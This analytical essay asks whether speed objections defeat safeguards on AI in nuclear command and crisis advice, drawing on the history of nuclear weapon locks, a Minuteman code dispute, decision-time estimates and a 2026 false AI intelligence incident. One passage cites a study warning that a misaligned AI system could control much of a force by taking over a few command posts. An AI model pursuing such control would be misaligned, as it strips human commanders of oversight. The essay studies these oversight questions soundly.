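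Governments can check before a crisis where AI enters the launch process. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on all nuclear-armed states to update their fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how accidents or unauthorised launches could happen. It argues that human control means little if a leader depends on AI assessments or has to decide so fast that only AI can keep up. The reviews would take a lot of work, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems. They would slow the adoption of AI but not a president's response to an attack.

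A review could also produce the missing evidence on early warning. Crews could work through the same simulated attacks and false alarms with and without AI, while reviewers recorded how long the crews took to reach a checked answer and how often it was right. If AI saved no time after checking, banning it from early warning would not leave leaders less time to decide.

If using AI in early warning did save time, the speed objection would be a good argument against a complete warning ban. It would not defeat a narrower rule that let AI sort readings and point officers to the important ones, but required officers to see the sensor data themselves before reporting an attack. The objection doesn't apply to the launch ban, which protects time the president needs for the decision, and it applies to the advice ban only if a government makes that ban so broad that staff must redo their work. It is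 strongest against a complete ban on AI in early warning, which none of the commitments described here includes.

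## Emergency exemptions and the precedent of nuclear weapon locks

A government can use one rule for fast and slow crises if it requires a 20-minute source check but exempts decisions that can't wait for it. The check is impossible in a missile attack but easy in a blockade that lasts for weeks. Shanahan points out that nuclear decisions alone can leave leaders anything from minutes to weeks. An exemption written for the most urgent decisions would therefore leave most crisis advice under the normal rule.

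### Four kinds of exemption

Officials can exclude a class of systems in advance, let a commander waive the rule, approve certain actions beforehand, or let staff act first and answer to a review later. The times below are rough estimates:

| Exemption | Who invokes it | Time to invoke it | When it should end | How people could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded class | Whoever writes the rule, before a crisis | None | On a set review date | Relabel an ordinary system as urgent or defensive |
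| Waiver | A commander, during the crisis | Seconds, plus the time to reach the commander | With the mission, or after a few hours | Sign waivers as a matter of routine |
| Advance approval | An officer who confirms that the agreed conditions hold | Seconds to minutes | On a set date, or when conditions change | Stretch an old approval to fit a new case |
| Later review | The officer who acts | None | When the emergency ends, with a fixed deadline for the review | Do something irreversible and let the review lapse |

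ARI's five-second rule for autonomous weapons exempts a class of systems and also lets a commander waive the rule. Exempting a class suits weapons better than advice, because a Patriot battery usually faces short deadlines, while an AI adviser may assess a missile warning in the morning and a trade embargo in the afternoon. For advice, it makes more sense to tie the exemption to the deadline than to the system.

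An emergency waiver requires someone to judge whether the deadline is real. A waiver open to any commander in a hurry would have permitted the skipped checks that CNN's sources described before the Minab strike. A narrower waiver would apply only if an adversary or an outside event had set the deadline, and would require the officer to state what would be lost by waiting. A reviewer could later compare that claim with what happened.

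Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, but more autonomy for time-sensitive operations. These rules conflict in the most dangerous cases, such as a possible missile attack, which is both highly escalatory and urgent. They don't specify which rule would apply. Officials would have to decide beforehand, because arguing about an exemption could use up the time it was meant to save.

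Reviewing a decision afterward works for steps that leaders can reverse, such as starting bomber engines. It doesn't work for missile launches, because a missile can't be recalled, even if the officer who launched it by mistake is punished.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are a useful historical test of these designs. Officers objected that the locks would cause delay and might not work, and the government left some weapons without them.

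### How the first locks worked

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the United States to buying these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them.

Members of Congress inspected NATO bases in late 1960 and concluded that American custody of the nuclear weapons there was little more than token. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, which allowed deployment to resume.

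Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the equipment in a memo attached to the order. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock, which made the weapon operable only when it received a preset number. Some bombs were hard to fit with this device, so technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with a mechanical combination lock. Crews would keep the arming plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in self-destructing safes.

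Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single psychotic person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The equipment could not guarantee the fourth aim. Later locks came closer to doing so, because too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock would disable the weapon.

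Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. The largest cost about $23 million and added the other NATO weapons, including those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the largest, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964.

Even this programme provided no lock for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, because its size and possible use near the front made it a difficult case. The exclusion left the weapon without this protection near the front, where an enemy could most easily have captured it.

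### The military's objections

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The locks were originally called "prescribed action links", and officials adopted "permissive" partly because it sounded less restrictive.

Wiesner wrote that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less reliable. Getting the number to the crew was the harder problem. He thought this should be possible wherever a headquarters could transmit an order to fire, an ability it needed anyway to have any control.

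General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was less confident. At a closed 1962 hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he warned that hastily installed locks could leave American forces "disarmed, in effect" if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the unlocking numbers or if communications failed. In AI safeguard terms, he was worried about a fail-closed control, which blocks action when it fails.

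His concern had a practical basis. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said one base had depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The committee had recommended a private short-wave network, and Lemnitzer expected better communications by the end of the year. These would reduce the risk of delay without removing the lock.

As another remedy, Wiesner suggested that commanders at any level could hold the lock's numbers, and that in an emergency the government could release them to the American custodian with the weapon. The unit would then be as ready as it had been before the lock was fitted. This is approval in advance, and its weakness is that it removes the protection during high tension, when Wiesner particularly wanted to prevent unauthorised use. Someone would have to reset the numbers after the crisis to restore the protection.

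The locks spread more slowly than the plan suggested. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top government priority in March of that year, yet many short-range weapons still lacked the locks in 1974. Even in 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks. Missile submarines, which are hard to reach by radio, went without coded locks for decades and instead used procedures that required many crew members.

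### Eight zeros on the Minuteman panel

The most contested exemption, if it was one, concerned Minuteman, a missile kept in American silos. Bruce Blair, whose timeline for a missile attack appears earlier, was a launch control officer during his Air Force service from 1972 to 1974. His post controlled ten Minuteman missiles and was the backup for 40 more, according to the National Park Service.

Blair claimed that the unlock code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. When a congressional committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

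Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. According to the edition in force in June 1973, the eight code switches would normally be set to zeros. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned another switch 45 degrees, and the checklist had no step for entering a different code. By the March 1978 edition, the Air Force had fitted new panels, and the checklist required crews to enter a code that arrived in the launch order.

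He also quoted the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which described a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from it. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it shows that crews already had the code they needed. The Air Force may have meant that a panel's normal setting was not a "code", but if every crew knew the number, it could not have stopped them from launching without permission.

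The evidence about motive is weaker. In a 2004 essay, Blair claimed that the Air Force had chosen zeros because it worried more about obstacles to a timely launch than about an unauthorised launch. The manuals describe how the panel worked but give no reason for the setting.

The zeros also did not break Kennedy's 1962 order, which covered weapons assigned to NATO. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on that missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. Blair accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of the order.

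The Air Force adopted a real code partly to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer missile crews, which meant the remaining crews would be on duty more often and would need to sleep during shifts. A code from outside would prevent an unauthorised launch while one of the two crew members slept. The Air Force accepted this stricter lock partly because it could then more easily relax the rule that both crew members stay alert.

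### How much delay the locks caused

The code added little time because it came with the launch order, which crews had to wait for anyway. Crews also had to enter the code, and no published test gives a time for that step alone. But Blair later estimated that their entire checklist, including entering the code, took a little more than a minute.

According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, Minuteman crews still need codes from the National Security Agency and Strategic Command. The National Security Archive says the missiles stayed on "hair trigger" alert after the Cold War. The military has therefore required codes for decades under a policy of keeping missiles ready for rapid launch.

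Lemnitzer's worst case remains untested, since no country has fought a nuclear war with locked weapons. The record shows that a code need not slow a launch when communications work, but not how many crews would be left without a code after an attack on their headquarters.

### Controls that protect a commander and controls that constrain one

Delay alone doesn't explain which locks the military accepted, and *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) offers another explanation. The study, published in October 2026 by the research group Forethought, is about armed forces in which AI systems replace many of the people who now carry out orders. Those people can, in rare cases, question or refuse an order. Without them, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system might need to take over only a few posts to control much of the force.

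Torges draws on three types of safeguard from nuclear command:

- Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, for example by requiring codes that prove where an order came from.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised post can reach. Using different numbers for different weapons, an option in Wiesner's memo, would help to do this.
- Soundness of command checks the order itself, by requiring a second party's agreement or letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

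Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want the first two, because these keep outsiders from taking control of their forces. They often resist the third because it limits what they can do themselves, and it usually can't be introduced without their consent. In US nuclear command, for example, an elaborate system of codes confirms that a launch order came from the president, but no second official has to agree with it.

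Locks on nuclear weapons protected Kennedy's authority by preventing an officer or an ally from starting a nuclear war without him. The same locks constrained officers in the field, who could no longer physically fire without permission. The military later grew more willing to accept the locks because they let commanders spread weapons out in a crisis while keeping control over their use.

Torges writes about control of forces, but a similar divide probably exists for AI advice. A minister has an obvious interest in signed data that an enemy can't forge, but may be less keen on a log that an inquiry can read, or an independent team that can tell the cabinet the minister is wrong.

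### Was speed the real objection?

At the 1962 hearing, Lemnitzer and Holifield accepted locks on weapons that allies might get hold of, but were much more reluctant to put them on weapons entirely in American hands. Holifield said locks on those weapons might cause "operational obstruction or delay". Yet a lost code would disable an allied bomb too, and even Wiesner's smallest programme included locks for allied quick-reaction aircraft, for which a delay would have been especially serious.

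This has an innocent explanation, although it looks like an objection to being checked. A lock on an allied base reduced the risk that a foreign government or rebellious officers would seize the weapon, so it offered a larger benefit for the same delay. Holifield also had no command of his own to protect. He could sincerely believe the delay was worth risking in one place but not the other.

The State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) gives more reason for suspicion. It found the "general tenor" of a paper by the Joint Chiefs disturbing. It said the paper gave the impression that field commanders who thought they were under attack would use their weapons almost automatically, without waiting for the president. The purpose of the lock was to delay such commanders. But the analysis was one department's reading of another's paper during an argument over who should control the weapons,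 so it is weak evidence of what the chiefs intended.

The speed objection therefore probably included some resistance to being checked, though we can't tell from the record how much. One way to distinguish this resistance from concern about delay is to remove the delay and see whether the objection remains. A general who drops it after getting a reliable radio link was probably worried about time. An official who still opposes a log that takes microseconds to write, or a second assessment that will finish before the first, has some other reason. That reason may be good, such as secrecy or cost, but the official needs to justify it separately.

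### Where the comparison with AI advice fails

A nuclear weapon lock checks permission by matching a code, which is much easier than checking whether advice is right. A correct code doesn't show that the order is wise, and an AI adviser's report can carry a valid signature and still rest on a false sighting. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses a case of false AI intelligence during the Iran war to argue that a person in the loop does not remove this danger.

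Officials can also prepare a code years before they need it. They can test an AI adviser in advance, but they can check a report only after it is written. The small delay from Minuteman codes therefore supports using prepared approvals and automatic signature checks, but it isn't evidence that a source check can be equally quick.

Advice is also harder to block than a weapon. The design in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) comes closest to a lock by preventing a model's output from directly triggering the use of force. But a president could still believe a bad recommendation and order a strike with a valid code.

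## Does the speed objection apply only to a few safeguards?

Codes added little delay to a Minuteman launch when communications worked, and many of the proposed safeguards on AI advice would take seconds or less. Supporters of those safeguards can therefore argue that the speed objection covers far fewer of them than its holders suggest. This narrowing argument has four premises:

1. A safeguard delays a decision only if it lengthens the critical path, and makes the decision late only if the delay exceeds the slack.
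2. Logging, provenance marking and testing before a crisis add almost nothing to the critical path.
3. Sign-off and independent analysis take minutes to hours, but most crises allow longer than that.
4. A ban on AI-ordered launch adds no step to the decision.

The conclusion is that the speed objection holds only for safeguards that need people's time when leaders have minutes to decide.

### Safeguards and decision windows

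The entries below are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Safeguard | Window of days | Window of hours | Window of minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and training before the crisis | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| Logging | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible, if the adviser keeps working when the log fails |
| Labels, signatures and source lists | Negligible | Minutes, if readers follow them up | Seconds to read, with no time to follow up |
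| Staff approval | Fits | Usually fits | Could take most of the window |
| Source check | Fits | Fits if staff keep it short | Does not fit |
| Second analysis by people | Fits | Fits if there is an hour or two of slack | Does not fit |
| Ban on AI-ordered launch | No added step | No added step | No added step |
| Narrow ban on AI launch advice | Perhaps hours | Perhaps hours | Little or no delay |
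| Wide ban on any AI-made material in nuclear advice | Perhaps days | Too slow if staff must redo work | No time to redo anything |
| Ban on AI in missile warning | Rarely matters | Rarely matters | Perhaps a few minutes |

Most of these entries support the narrowing argument. When a decision must be made within minutes, the safeguards that cause trouble are mainly those that need people to read, check or compare something. But the wide ban on AI-made material could delay a decision even in a crisis that lasts for days, because staff would have to redo work. The conclusion is therefore too narrow, although no government has clearly promised such a wide ban.

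### Three safeguards on one decision

Suppose staff apply three safeguards to one AI-assisted assessment. Reading the labels takes one minute, sign-off takes ten minutes, and a disputed second analysis adds 85 minutes. If staff complete these steps in sequence, the total is 96 minutes.

Ninety-six minutes is 0.7% of a ten-day window, 27% of a six-hour window and nearly ten times a ten-minute window. The six-hour window is tighter than it seems, because staff need much of it for other work. If that work takes four hours, they finish with 24 minutes to spare, but if it takes five, they finish 36 minutes late.

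They could shorten the process by reading the labels and approving the AI's assessment during the first 25 of the 85 minutes, when they are only waiting for the human team to finish. If they also limited reconciliation to 15 minutes, the total delay would fall to 40 minutes. If an officer had to approve the final text as well, that would take another ten minutes.

Even 40 minutes is four times the ten-minute window. Of these three safeguards, only the labels would be practical within ten minutes, and the reader would have no time to ask about them.

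### Crises without a fixed deadline

The comparison with slack assumes that an option stays fully available until a deadline and then disappears. Some options work like that, such as firing a missile before a warhead hits its silo. But in the regional nuclear war that Chambers and colleagues describe, the risk grows as the president waits, so even a delay that fits within the slack increases it.

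A government can compare that cost with the benefit of a check. The check is worth its delay if

e × E > q × L

where e is the chance that it catches a serious error, E is the harm from acting on that error, q is the chance that the delay loses an option, and L is the harm from losing it.

In the earlier invented example, a 20-minute check caught a serious error in 4 of every 100 assessments, so e is 4%. Suppose the chance of losing the option rises by one percentage point an hour. The check then raises that chance by a third of a percentage point, so it is worth doing unless losing the option would be more than 12 times as bad as acting on the error.

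So a short delay within the slack still does some harm, but that harm can be small compared with the harm from the errors a check would catch. Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities in a real crisis. The formula is still useful because an official who wants to skip a check has to state which option the delay would lose and how likely that loss is.

### Small delays across many decisions

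A safeguard that barely delays one decision can overload the people who handle hundreds. Suppose an officer works eight hours a day during a ten-day crisis and spends 11 minutes reading the labels on each AI-assisted assessment and approving it. If 200 assessments arrive over the ten days, a simple queueing formula gives an average of about 20 minutes from arrival to approval. If 400 arrive, the average rises to more than two hours, because the officer has almost no spare time to clear a backlog.

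AI could easily cause that doubling. In an Air Force experiment called DASH-2, two companies' software each produced the 6,000 solutions an hour mentioned earlier, according to the U.S. Department of War. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

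People don't need to approve solutions that no one will use. If the software sent them only its best three solutions for each of the 20 problems, reviewing all 60 would take ten hours at ten minutes each. This would save a lot of work, but the software might discard the option a commander would have chosen. Adding a second officer would also bring the average for 400 assessments back to about 20 minutes.

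The objection that delays add up therefore still holds, but mainly as a reason to have more reviewers and to decide in advance what needs review. A government that can't find trained reviewers during a crisis would have to check less or wait longer, even if it had days to decide.

Common rules can save time when allies respond to a crisis together. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance data but different AI settings. One fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. The mismatch delays the strike and wastes aircraft fuel. Kreps proposes shared thresholds under which staff could act at once on high-confidence outputs, review medium-confidence ones and collect more information on the rest. This would shorten the queue for human review, but its reliability depends on how well the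 confidence scores predict errors, and several leading models have been highly confident in wrong answers.

It is easier to add reviewers than to find more of a leader's time. Suppose a president spends three hours a day on a crisis and reads ten AI-assisted papers in that time. Reading the labels takes a minute per paper, or ten minutes in total. If two of the papers come with a disputed second analysis that takes ten minutes to weigh, the safeguards use half an hour, a sixth of the president's time on the crisis.

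Staff can read the labels for the president, but the president has to weigh the disagreements. AI advice takes up attention even without safeguards. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which participants used AI tools with graphs and threat warnings. Several groups thought the timing and presentation of such tools' output could shift a group's focus, as could the predictions themselves.

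### Rare decisions with the highest stakes

Most crises last for weeks or months, which favours the argument that the speed objection applies only to a few safeguards. But counting crises gives a missile attack no more weight than a border dispute. If one late decision could lead to a country's destruction, a safeguard that works well in hundreds of slower crises might still do more harm than good.

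High stakes are also a reason to check. A 20-minute check during a missile attack would almost certainly use up the time available to launch under attack, so q in the formula is close to 100%. If e were still 4%, the check would be worthwhile only if acting on an error were more than 25 times as bad as losing the option to launch.

For missile warnings, though, 4% is probably far too low, because most warnings of an attack would be false. E is also enormous, since acting on a false warning could start a nuclear war, while submarines that would survive an attack limit L. Even in the shortest window, then, speed isn't obviously worth more than certainty.

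Chambers and colleagues considered removing the option of prompt nuclear use and advised against it. They accept that removing it could reduce the risk of a hurried mistake, but the president would then lack the option in extreme circumstances, and adversaries would know it. That loss should be counted in L, and it could make L large even if no attack ever came.

The narrowing argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because it already exempts decisions that can't wait. In practice, though, staff who have spent years waiting for second analyses might keep waiting when minutes count. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medicine, cites research in which people under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, recall and overall performance got worse. An exemption is therefore more likely to work if crews have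 practised it than if they have to figure it out during an attack.

The speed objection remains strong against slow checks when a decision must be made within minutes, but it is no reason to drop them in a crisis that leaves days to decide.

### Faster rivals and shorter windows

The claim that most crises allow enough time is based on past crises, and AI may shorten future ones. The clearest warning comes from cyber defence. The contributor to The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A review that once took a small part of the available time could now take all of it.

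*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk, describes how this might spread to nuclear decisions. If AI makes conventional war faster, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning or give commanders authority to fire. The article also says that AI could instead give leaders more time by detecting missiles faster. It finds too little evidence to say which effect will be larger.

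The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a scenario close to the speed objection, in which states that strictly limit AI in nuclear command keep the world fairly stable while less cautious rivals outpace them. More than 60 officials and specialists discussed this and three other imagined futures at a workshop in April 2025. The organisers wrote the rivals' lead into the scenario and asked participants not to "fight the scenario", so the lead is an assumption rather than a finding.

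A rival's faster computers shorten the time a government has to decide only if the rival can use its speed to remove an option, for example by breaking into a network before the defender has repaired it. A long-range missile still takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and ships and troops still need days to cross an ocean. A government that receives a six-hour ultimatum still has six hours, however quickly the rival wrote it.

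AI can also give the defender more spare time. Suppose staff have six hours and need four for their work, which leaves 120 minutes for the 96 minutes of safeguards. If a faster rival cuts the window to five hours and AI cuts the staff's work to three, they still have 120 minutes. If the window falls to four hours, they have only 60 minutes for the safeguards and will finish 36 minutes late.

Air Force experiments suggest how much time AI can save. In DASH-2, human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans of attack, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). Some of the AI plans would have failed because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Department of War nonetheless reported that the software was as accurate as people. Both accounts can be right if many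 of the human plans would also have failed.

The next experiment supports that reading. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people took around 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were workable. AI systems needed less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were workable. The comparison somewhat favors AI because it compares the best system with typical human results, but the time saved is large either way.

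If sign-off took ten minutes, an AI plan would be ready after 11 minutes, eight minutes sooner than a human plan. A rival that skipped sign-off would have its plan after one minute. Those ten minutes could decide an engagement with a moving target, but they would matter much less to a cabinet choosing between a blockade and an air strike.

Governments can also give themselves more time to decide. Chambers and colleagues recommend looking for earlier signs of an attack and preparing a handbook for nuclear crises. They also want better-protected nuclear forces, so that a president would lose less by waiting. These measures would leave time for safeguards without removing any checks.

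The worry about faster rivals is still a reason to keep measuring whether safeguards fit the time available. A second analysis that fits easily today may not fit in five years, especially in cyber conflict. But the worry doesn't apply to logging or a ban on AI-ordered launch, because they would add almost no delay however short the available time became.

### Do the quick safeguards protect enough?

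A critic could accept everything in the table and still object that the fast safeguards may not prevent errors. A log records a mistake without stopping it, and people can ignore a label. If only the slow safeguards catch errors, the speed objection still applies to every useful safeguard.

An incident in spring 2026, which one source believed "almost started a war", gives this criticism some force. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The military prepared to board the ship. According to Keating's summary of the story, military planes were already in the air before anyone discovered that an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo.

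The published accounts don't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. A complete log would help investigators find out, but it wouldn't have stopped the planes. A label might have prompted someone to ask where the claim came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where its data came from. A list of sources would address that problem in seconds, but someone would still have had to find out what was on the ship.

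Other quick safeguards do more. Testing can find a fault before it affects any decision, and a ban on AI-ordered launch prevents a computer error from starting a nuclear war by itself. Logs also protect later decisions. Kreps argues that commanders can't diagnose mistakes and improve without records.

Slow safeguards can be weak too. The Cipher Brief's contributor calls rubber-stamping "the worst of both options", because it slows the system down without making it safer.

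The criticism is right about errors in a particular piece of advice. Tests can't reveal whether today's report about a ship is true, and catching such an error usually takes people's time. A government that kept only the quick safeguards could therefore act quickly on false reports.

The speed objection therefore applies more widely than the narrowing argument implies. It applies to human checks whenever there is little spare time or reviewers are overloaded, even if the crisis lasts for days, and to bans so broad that staff must redo their work. It doesn't apply to logging, automatic marking, testing done in advance or a ban on letting AI order a launch.

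### When delay helps and when it loses an option

Some delay improves a decision. Elbaum and Panter point out that leaders bargaining in a crisis often need to slow down so that calmer judgment can prevail, as Kennedy believed had happened in October 1962.

Extra time can help because people may begin to doubt an assessment that first seemed convincing, or hear from an ally who knows something they don't. The other side may also send a message or halt its forces, and a leader who has already struck can't take advantage of either.

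Some evidence from other settings suggests that removing a pause can make automation bias worse. According to *From 911 to Hospital*, studies have found that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to examine the problem themselves, and that having enough time after seeing a suggestion helps them judge it and reduces blind acceptance. These studies looked at individuals working with AI, and a cabinet may behave differently.

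A required pause may also help people who want to wait but don't want to look weak. One participant in Pogrebna and Paul's simulation observed that leaders may fear being seen as hesitant. Others noted that objecting becomes socially harder once a group has provisionally agreed. If the rules require a second analysis, nobody has to take the blame for asking for one. This benefit is plausible, but the workshop didn't test it.

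Delay helps only if someone uses the time. In the case of the Chinese ship, two hours spent checking the cargo might have kept the planes on the ground, while a two-hour wait in an officer's inbox would have achieved nothing. Chambers and colleagues likewise write that relieving time pressure "is not an end in itself". A safeguard should therefore be judged by the doubt or consultation it produces, not by the length of the wait.

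In other cases, delay does remove an option. An adversary that has seized territory can reinforce its troops, which makes them harder to remove. Chambers and colleagues add that an adversary might even use a nuclear weapon because it expected Washington to be too slow to respond. A government known to take days over every decision could encourage such an attack.

An hour or two of checking is unlikely to have that effect when the response would take hours or days anyway. Before skipping a check, officials can ask which option they would lose by waiting, when they would lose it, and whether another would work nearly as well. For example, a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours. A navy can probably still board it after the check if it is in the open sea, but may lose the chance if it is 20 miles from a friendly port.

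Fear can make an option seem more urgent than it is. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought that once leaders focus on a possible catastrophe, they may overlook options that are moderate or would give them more time. In the ship case, one such option would have been to keep the ship under surveillance while analysts checked the report.

### What exercises have measured

No published exercise appears to have timed a national crisis decision with and without these safeguards. The sorting in the table is therefore based largely on reasoning, along with evidence from software tests, missile warning and tactical planning.

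Pogrebna and Paul's workshop came closest. Groups went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, and the second added AI-made misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these, but before their discussion groups also received warnings about points where bias might enter. The second and third rounds therefore compare decisions without and with a safeguard, but the report gives no decision times. Every group also took the rounds in the same order, so practice could have explained a faster third round.

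Other exercises had different aims:

- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran eight tabletop exercises on surveillance technology in nuclear crises, with nearly 150 participants. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* explains that the organisers did not design them to produce replicable, quantifiable results.
- A wargame at George Mason University covered about 24 hours of decisions in an Arctic crisis (NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026)). AI played the adversary, so the game did not test advice to leaders.
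- *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play out nuclear crises against each other, which left no human decision process to time.

The Air Force's DASH experiments produced timing data, and Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later two-week event in the series. But choosing aircraft and weapons for a known target is a much narrower task than deciding whether to attack. People can also agree more easily on whether a flight plan works than on whether a threat to a rival was wise.

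Legal research offers a better model for timing human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases that a court may decide without hearing from the defendant. Participants reviewed 12 cases, with or without an AI assistant, and had up to ten minutes for each. The software recorded their decisions, their confidence and the time they spent on each legal requirement. If time ran out, it marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a reviewer who was too slow let the case through without fully checking it.

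Researchers could adapt that design to a crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* already calls for more experimental wargames to observe people and machines working together under pressure. In one such game, researchers might randomly assign 40 teams to work with or without sign-off and a second analysis, and plant a false report in the AI adviser's material. Each team would face one crisis with a six-hour deadline and another with a ten-minute deadline. Observers would record when the team decided, whether it found the false report and how much of the leader's time the safeguards took.

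Experienced officials are hard to recruit for a whole day, and players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. The results would still be better than estimates. If teams with the safeguards regularly missed the six-hour deadline, the speed objection would apply to many more crises than the table suggests. If they met the deadline but failed to spot the false report as often as the other teams did, the safeguards would have failed for a reason unrelated to speed.
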